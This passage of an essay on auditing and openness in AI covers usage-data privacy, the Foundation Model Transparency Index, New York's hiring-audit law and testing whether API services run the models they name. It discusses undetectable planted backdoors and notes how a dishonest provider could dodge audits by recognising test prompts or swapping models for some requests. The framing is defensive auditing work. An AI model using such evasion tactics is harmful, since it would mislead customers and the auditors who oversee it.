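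A recomputation scheme would not need a backdoor if the developer supplied its own data to the sealed facility. But the scheme might still count as a government search if the law forced the developer to include its users' chats. A check that only confirms which model produced an answer would be easier to defend than one that also searches the chats for forbidden uses, even if no person reads the chats in either case.

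### When usage figures reveal what people do

Lu's distinction between measures and contents is useful, but some measures reveal a lot about contents. Suppose a start-up normally rents 50 chips, rents 5,000 from March to May, then returns to 50. Anyone who sees those figures can guess that it has trained a new model and may soon release it. The payment details could show who is backing it. A competitor would pay for that information, and a government that also buys AI services might use it in a negotiation.

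Finer measurements can expose users as well. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that the size and timing of a chatbot's encrypted messages could reveal, without decryption, whether a user was asking about a particular topic. A rule that let regulators collect all technical measurements but banned them from reading chats might therefore not keep the subject of a chat private.

Lu uses the *Carpenter* ruling on phone location records to defend encrypted files. But those records were metadata, so a customer could use the same reasoning to challenge the collection of detailed usage records over several years. The challenge would be weaker if the provider reported only a monthly total, or only whether the total had passed a legal limit.

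Lu acknowledges that giving regulators less information has a drawback. The amount of computing a customer uses is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the customer is building a dangerous model or a harmless one of the same size. A regulator could start with the total and ask for more only about customers above the limit, preferably through a check that gives only a yes-or-no answer.

The law should also limit how detailed the data can be. One reading a month gives a regulator 12 figures a year for each customer, while 1,000 power readings a second would give more than 30 billion a year for each chip. Both are objective measures, so a law that permits "usage data" could allow either if it doesn't specify how often a provider may record the data or how long it may keep the records.

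## What transparency and openness do and do not guarantee

Inspectors and auditors need special access because companies keep most of the evidence private. If a company publishes the evidence, anyone can examine it, and nobody has to rely on an auditor the company chose. But companies use the word "open" for several kinds of publication, and each lets readers check different things.

### Reports, code, weights and data

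Suppose our chatbot company wants to be open. It could publish a report on its practices, its source code, its model weights or its training data.

A report would give outsiders a specific promise to cite, and regulators in many countries can punish a company that deceives its customers. But the report wouldn't show whether the company was keeping that promise.

A programmer with the source code could read the deletion program and notice that it skips the backups. Outsiders would still need reproducible builds and attestation to find out whether the company's servers run that program. The code also reveals little about the model. A program that runs a language model can be as short as a thousand lines, because the weights determine almost everything about the replies.

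Anyone with the model's weights and enough computing power could ask the model a million questions, or retrain it to see what it knows, without the company's permission. But they would not learn whether the company deletes chats, or anything about the separate filter that checks requests.

An auditor with the training data could search it directly for planted phrases. But if engineers had copied real users' chats into the data, publishing it would expose all of those chats. Open training data is therefore the hardest kind of openness to reconcile with privacy.

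| What the company publishes | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A report | What the company has promised, and whether that contradicts its earlier statements | Whether the company keeps the promise, and whether keeping it is enough |
| Source code | What the program would do if the company ran it | Whether the company runs it, and how the model behaves |
| Weights | How the model answers any question, and how it changes with further training | What data went into the model, and whether the company's online service uses the same weights |
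| Training data | Whether a particular text is in the published collection | Whether the collection is complete, and how the finished model behaves |

Few developers open everything. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open models in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None came with the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. The recipe must give enough detail for a skilled person to build an equivalent model, but it doesn't have to include the data itself.

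Some downloadable models also carry restrictive licences. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) cites Medium 3.5, from the French company Mistral, whose licence has a revenue-based exception. A public consortium in Switzerland was much more open, releasing a national model's weights, data and training code, which Tech.eu describes as unusual.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

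Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have graded AI developers' disclosures since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), their latest index, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 concern what went into the company's main model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and the consequences.

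Seven companies submitted their own answers to the questions. The researchers compiled answers for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. Each company could then object or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score on the index was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about the size and contents of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points. No company reported how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model, so readers can't tell whether a model with a high test score is capable or has memorized the answers.

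The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and part of the fall since then comes from a harder test. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept nine unchanged and made several stricter. In 2024 a company earned a point for describing several of its model's abilities in almost any terms, but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained the model to have. But some of the decline reflects less disclosure. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, and in 2025 it didn't. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stricter questions alone probably don't explain drops that large.

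Companies that release their weights scored higher on average, mainly because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which make some of the best-known open models, all finished in the bottom half. Writer, which keeps its model's weights private, came second with 72.

### Why a disclosed practice may not be followed

As Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out, the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. It also can't show whether the company does what it discloses. For example, a developer earns a point for publishing its policy on keeping and deleting data. Our chatbot company could earn that point by clearly describing its 30-day rule, and would keep it even if an engineer had switched off the deletion program for a week in March.

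A full account would also have to explain what happens to copies in the training data. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, didn't explain whether or how a user's deletion request affects those copies.

A company can also follow a published practice and still be unsafe. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed the level of risk at which they would take action such as holding back a model. Each earned the point for stating a level, and the researchers didn't judge whether it was low enough. A company can earn some points by explaining that it lacks a figure, such as its energy use, and naming the supplier that has it.

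Readers can check a test result if the company publishes what they need to repeat the test. Twelve of the 13 companies published results about their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and questions behind them. Only IBM did so for its risk tests. Companies can also leave out the passages readers most need, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's study of its research.

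Still, a published practice gives auditors something to test a company against, and companies sometimes publish one when asked. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights from theft found that 11 had published nothing about how they did it. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index had described their protections, some because the researchers asked.

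### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

The main figure in such an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. The hiring program described earlier chose about 34% of white applicants and 15% of black applicants, so its impact ratio for black applicants would be about 0.44. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.44 and keep using the program. The rules also let auditors decide how to access a tool and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, so applicants may not know how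 much work went into a published ratio.

Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study led by Lucas Wright, 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13, less than 5% in each case.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools fall outside the legal definition, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether the law applies to them. The lawyer Reid Skibell made the same criticism, telling Law360 that an employer can "unilaterally opt out". An employer with a ratio of 0.44 has a good reason to opt out, because publishing that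 figure would give evidence to any rejected applicant who wanted to sue.

Weak enforcement made it even safer for employers to stay silent. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city department responsible for the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*.

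The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. An official who reads employers' websites can spot a defective audit report, but can't tell whether an employer that posted no report should have. Rejected applicants can't help much, since they are unlikely to complain about software they've never heard of. To enforce the law, the city would have to find out which employers use these tools, perhaps from the companies that sell them. That would require inspection powers, but not necessarily access to applicants' records.

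Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They work for a consultancy that performs these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. City & State (2026) reported that the city also relies on its own agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

### Why readable weights are not understood weights

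Anyone can inspect the weights of an open model, but reading them won't show whether the model refuses requests for help with weapons. A refusal comes from billions of weights acting together, so people learn about a model mainly by running it.

Each line of source code has a fixed meaning, so a careful reviewer who reached the right line of our deletion program would see that it skipped the backups. By contrast, interpretability researchers can explain only a small part of what a large model does. They can sometimes connect a pattern of activity inside a model to an idea, and change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening that pattern.

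Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately planted faults can't feasibly be found by inspecting a model. Publishing the weights therefore can't prove that a model is free of such faults. An auditor worried about sabotage also needs evidence of how the developer made the model, including where the data came from and who could change the model during training.

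### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Open weights make it much easier to check whether an online service is running the model it claims to run. Many people use open models through these services because the models are too large for their own computers. A service can save money by running a compressed version or a cheaper model, and its customers see only the text it returns. An auditor can download the genuine weights, run them, and compare their output with the service's.

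Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to do this cheaply. They sent a service a set of prompts, such as the opening words of 25 Wikipedia passages, and collected an average of ten replies to each. They also collected replies to the same prompts from their own copy of the model. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so even two replies from the same model differ. The researchers therefore asked whether the service's replies differed from the copy's by more than chance would explain. They calculated

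*D* = S(copy, copy) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(copy, service)

where S is the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character. If both sets come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero. If the service runs something else, its replies match one another better than they match the copy's, and *D* rises. To find out how large *D* can get by luck, the researchers compared the copy with itself many times.

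In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered four Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each test cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on one task its version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

That doesn't prove that Perplexity had secretly switched models, because compression, extra training, a hidden watermark or a programming mistake could also raise *D*. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded that company. The results are also more than two years old, and the services may have changed since then.

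#### How a dishonest service could escape

A provider that recognises a test can answer it with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that specially constructed questions are easy to recognise, so an auditor should send requests that look like ordinary use.

A service could also switch models for only one request in ten. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that nobody could detect this from a single reply. Detection is harder still because honest services use different settings and hidden instructions, which also change the text. The paper distinguishes the two cases by how likely the named model is to produce the replies. A change of settings makes the whole batch slightly more or less likely, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that remain unlikely whatever the settings.

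Other recent work tries to avoid false accusations. *AgentProv* (2026) argues that text-based tests can wrongly condemn an honest service, so it compares which software tools a model chooses to use. It detected the difference in all 630 pairs of model versions it tried. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests 16 models and estimates the share of requests a service has switched to another model. Both papers tested known models, which are easier to judge than a company trying to hide something.

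Auditors have plenty to investigate in the market for access to AI models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer access to leading models in countries the developers don't serve. They found 17, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at three of the resellers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity check and three more differed substantially from the official service. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but about 37% through the resellers.

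Most of these models were closed, so the researchers had to compare against the developers' own services and trust that those were genuine. With an open model, the standard for comparison is a file that anyone can keep and identify by its fingerprint. In both cases, a pass applies only to the time of the test, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a reseller could switch models the next day. Regular testing or attestation would leave less time unchecked.

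These tests use invented questions, so the auditor doesn't see anyone's chats. The resellers are a greater danger to privacy because every question passes through their computers, and individuals who can't be reliably identified run 15 of the 17.

### An open tool works on anyone

Publishing a monitoring tool lets people check that it does only what its makers claim, but also lets others use it. If our company publishes the program that counts weapons requests, an employer could download it, set it to look for talk of a strike and run it on staff messages. The employer could also delete any safeguard in the code, such as a minimum group size.

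A licence won't prevent software from being used for surveillance. Under the open-source definition that Mozilla uses, a licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of activity. A developer could add a ban on surveillance, but the software would then no longer be open source, and copyright law would be unlikely to deter a secret police force.

People already use open tools in ways that others would rather prevent. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 unofficial resellers ran on open-source software for managing access to AI models. But openness also helped outsiders learn about the weakness in Clio, because Annamalai and colleagues used its published design to build the copy they attacked.

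Open weights create a similar problem. Anthropic could refuse to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance because Anthropic controls access to Claude. The developer of an open model can't refuse anyone who has already downloaded it, and may never learn what they do with it.

Keeping audit software secret would probably not stop a determined government, which can hire programmers to write its own. Secrecy would hinder a small employer or a jealous spouse more, but it would also keep users from finding out what the auditor's program does to them. It seems better to publish the program and restrict access to the chats, since the program can't reveal anything without them.

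### When people can see but not act

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and can understand it without being able to hold its owners accountable. They challenge the common assumption that transparency leads to understanding, and understanding to accountability.

Publishing a model's weights does not ensure that anyone can understand what the model does. Disclosures can also be too large to understand. A company that answered every question about its filter by publishing ten million lines of logs could claim to be completely open while hiding the one line that mattered among them. And a system may have changed by the time anybody has worked out what the published version did.

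To illustrate the second failure, suppose those logs show everyone that the filter was off for a week. The company may put up with the criticism if no regulator can fine it and its customers have nowhere else to go. Ananny and Crawford also warn that disclosure can hurt people who had good reasons to stay hidden, such as a user whose question about an illness appears in the logs.

They want people to look beyond a system's code to the whole arrangement around it, including who built it, who profits from it and who has the power to change it. They don't conclude that secrecy is better. The audits of face software are a counterexample to the bleakest reading of their argument, because the named companies improved their products without a regulator ordering them to. But those companies faced competition and had reputations to protect, and the results fitted in a short table that any customer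 could understand.

### Who still holds the power in open AI

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West apply a similar argument to the AI industry in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024). They accept that open models can let people examine, reuse and adapt a system, but argue that a few large companies still control most of what it takes to build and sell AI, including computing power, data, the paid labour that prepares it, the main programming tools and the routes to customers.

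On this view, releasing a model can make a company more powerful. Outside programmers find the model's faults and build products around it for free, which helps make its design the standard. The company can also present itself as a champion of openness when it asks lawmakers for lighter rules.

The costs support much of this argument. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 810 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of ten leading AI chips of its generation. Gao and colleagues say most users have to rely on an outside service to run it. Training is even more expensive. Wan and colleagues report IBM's estimate that its Granite model, which has only 8 billion weights, cost about $10 million. IBM put the final pre-training run alone at $2 million, so even people with the code and data would need a lot of money to check that the published recipe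 produces the published model.

Openness also gives outsiders no say over future versions of a model. The strongest open models in Mozilla's survey were overwhelmingly Chinese, according to Tech.eu. A hospital in Tanzania can use one of them, but it can't choose what the developer trains into the next version or require the developer to release it.

### The case for openness

Supporters of openness can reply that most people will never control a leading AI company, but that a downloaded model still lets independent researchers repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model years later, even if its developer has lost interest or gone bankrupt. Closed services don't guarantee this, because their models can change overnight or disappear. Gao and colleagues could detect differences in Llama services only because Meta had published the weights.

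Researchers who study an open model also need no approval to publish, and the developer can't redact their findings or choose which staff to make available. But this freedom covers only the released model, so nobody could have used open weights to repeat METR's study of models Anthropic had not released.

Mozilla, a longtime advocate of open software, gives examples of people who built what they needed without permission. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model on a phone with no signal. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand makes speech models for a language with little commercial value. The broadcaster values control of the data more than complete openness, so its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Mozilla also estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in the length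 of tasks they can handle, which weakens the claim that people must accept a closed service to get a useful model.

The third reply matters most for surveillance. When people run a model on their own computers, no provider can log their questions. If a woman asks such a model about her heart pills, no company holds a copy that a court could order it to preserve, an engineer could search or an auditor could read. She no longer depends on a promise to delete her words after 30 days, but she still has to protect her own device, and the software around the model must not send her words elsewhere.

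Widder, Whittaker and West could accept all of this and still be right about the industry, because a person can gain privacy from a model even if the company that made it is far too powerful.

Local use also removes much of what an auditor would examine. Nobody can sample real conversations to see how often the safeguards fail, and the user can train the safeguards away. A company can fix a dangerous fault in its online chatbot for everyone the same afternoon, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Auditors therefore have to do their most demanding tests on an open model before its release.
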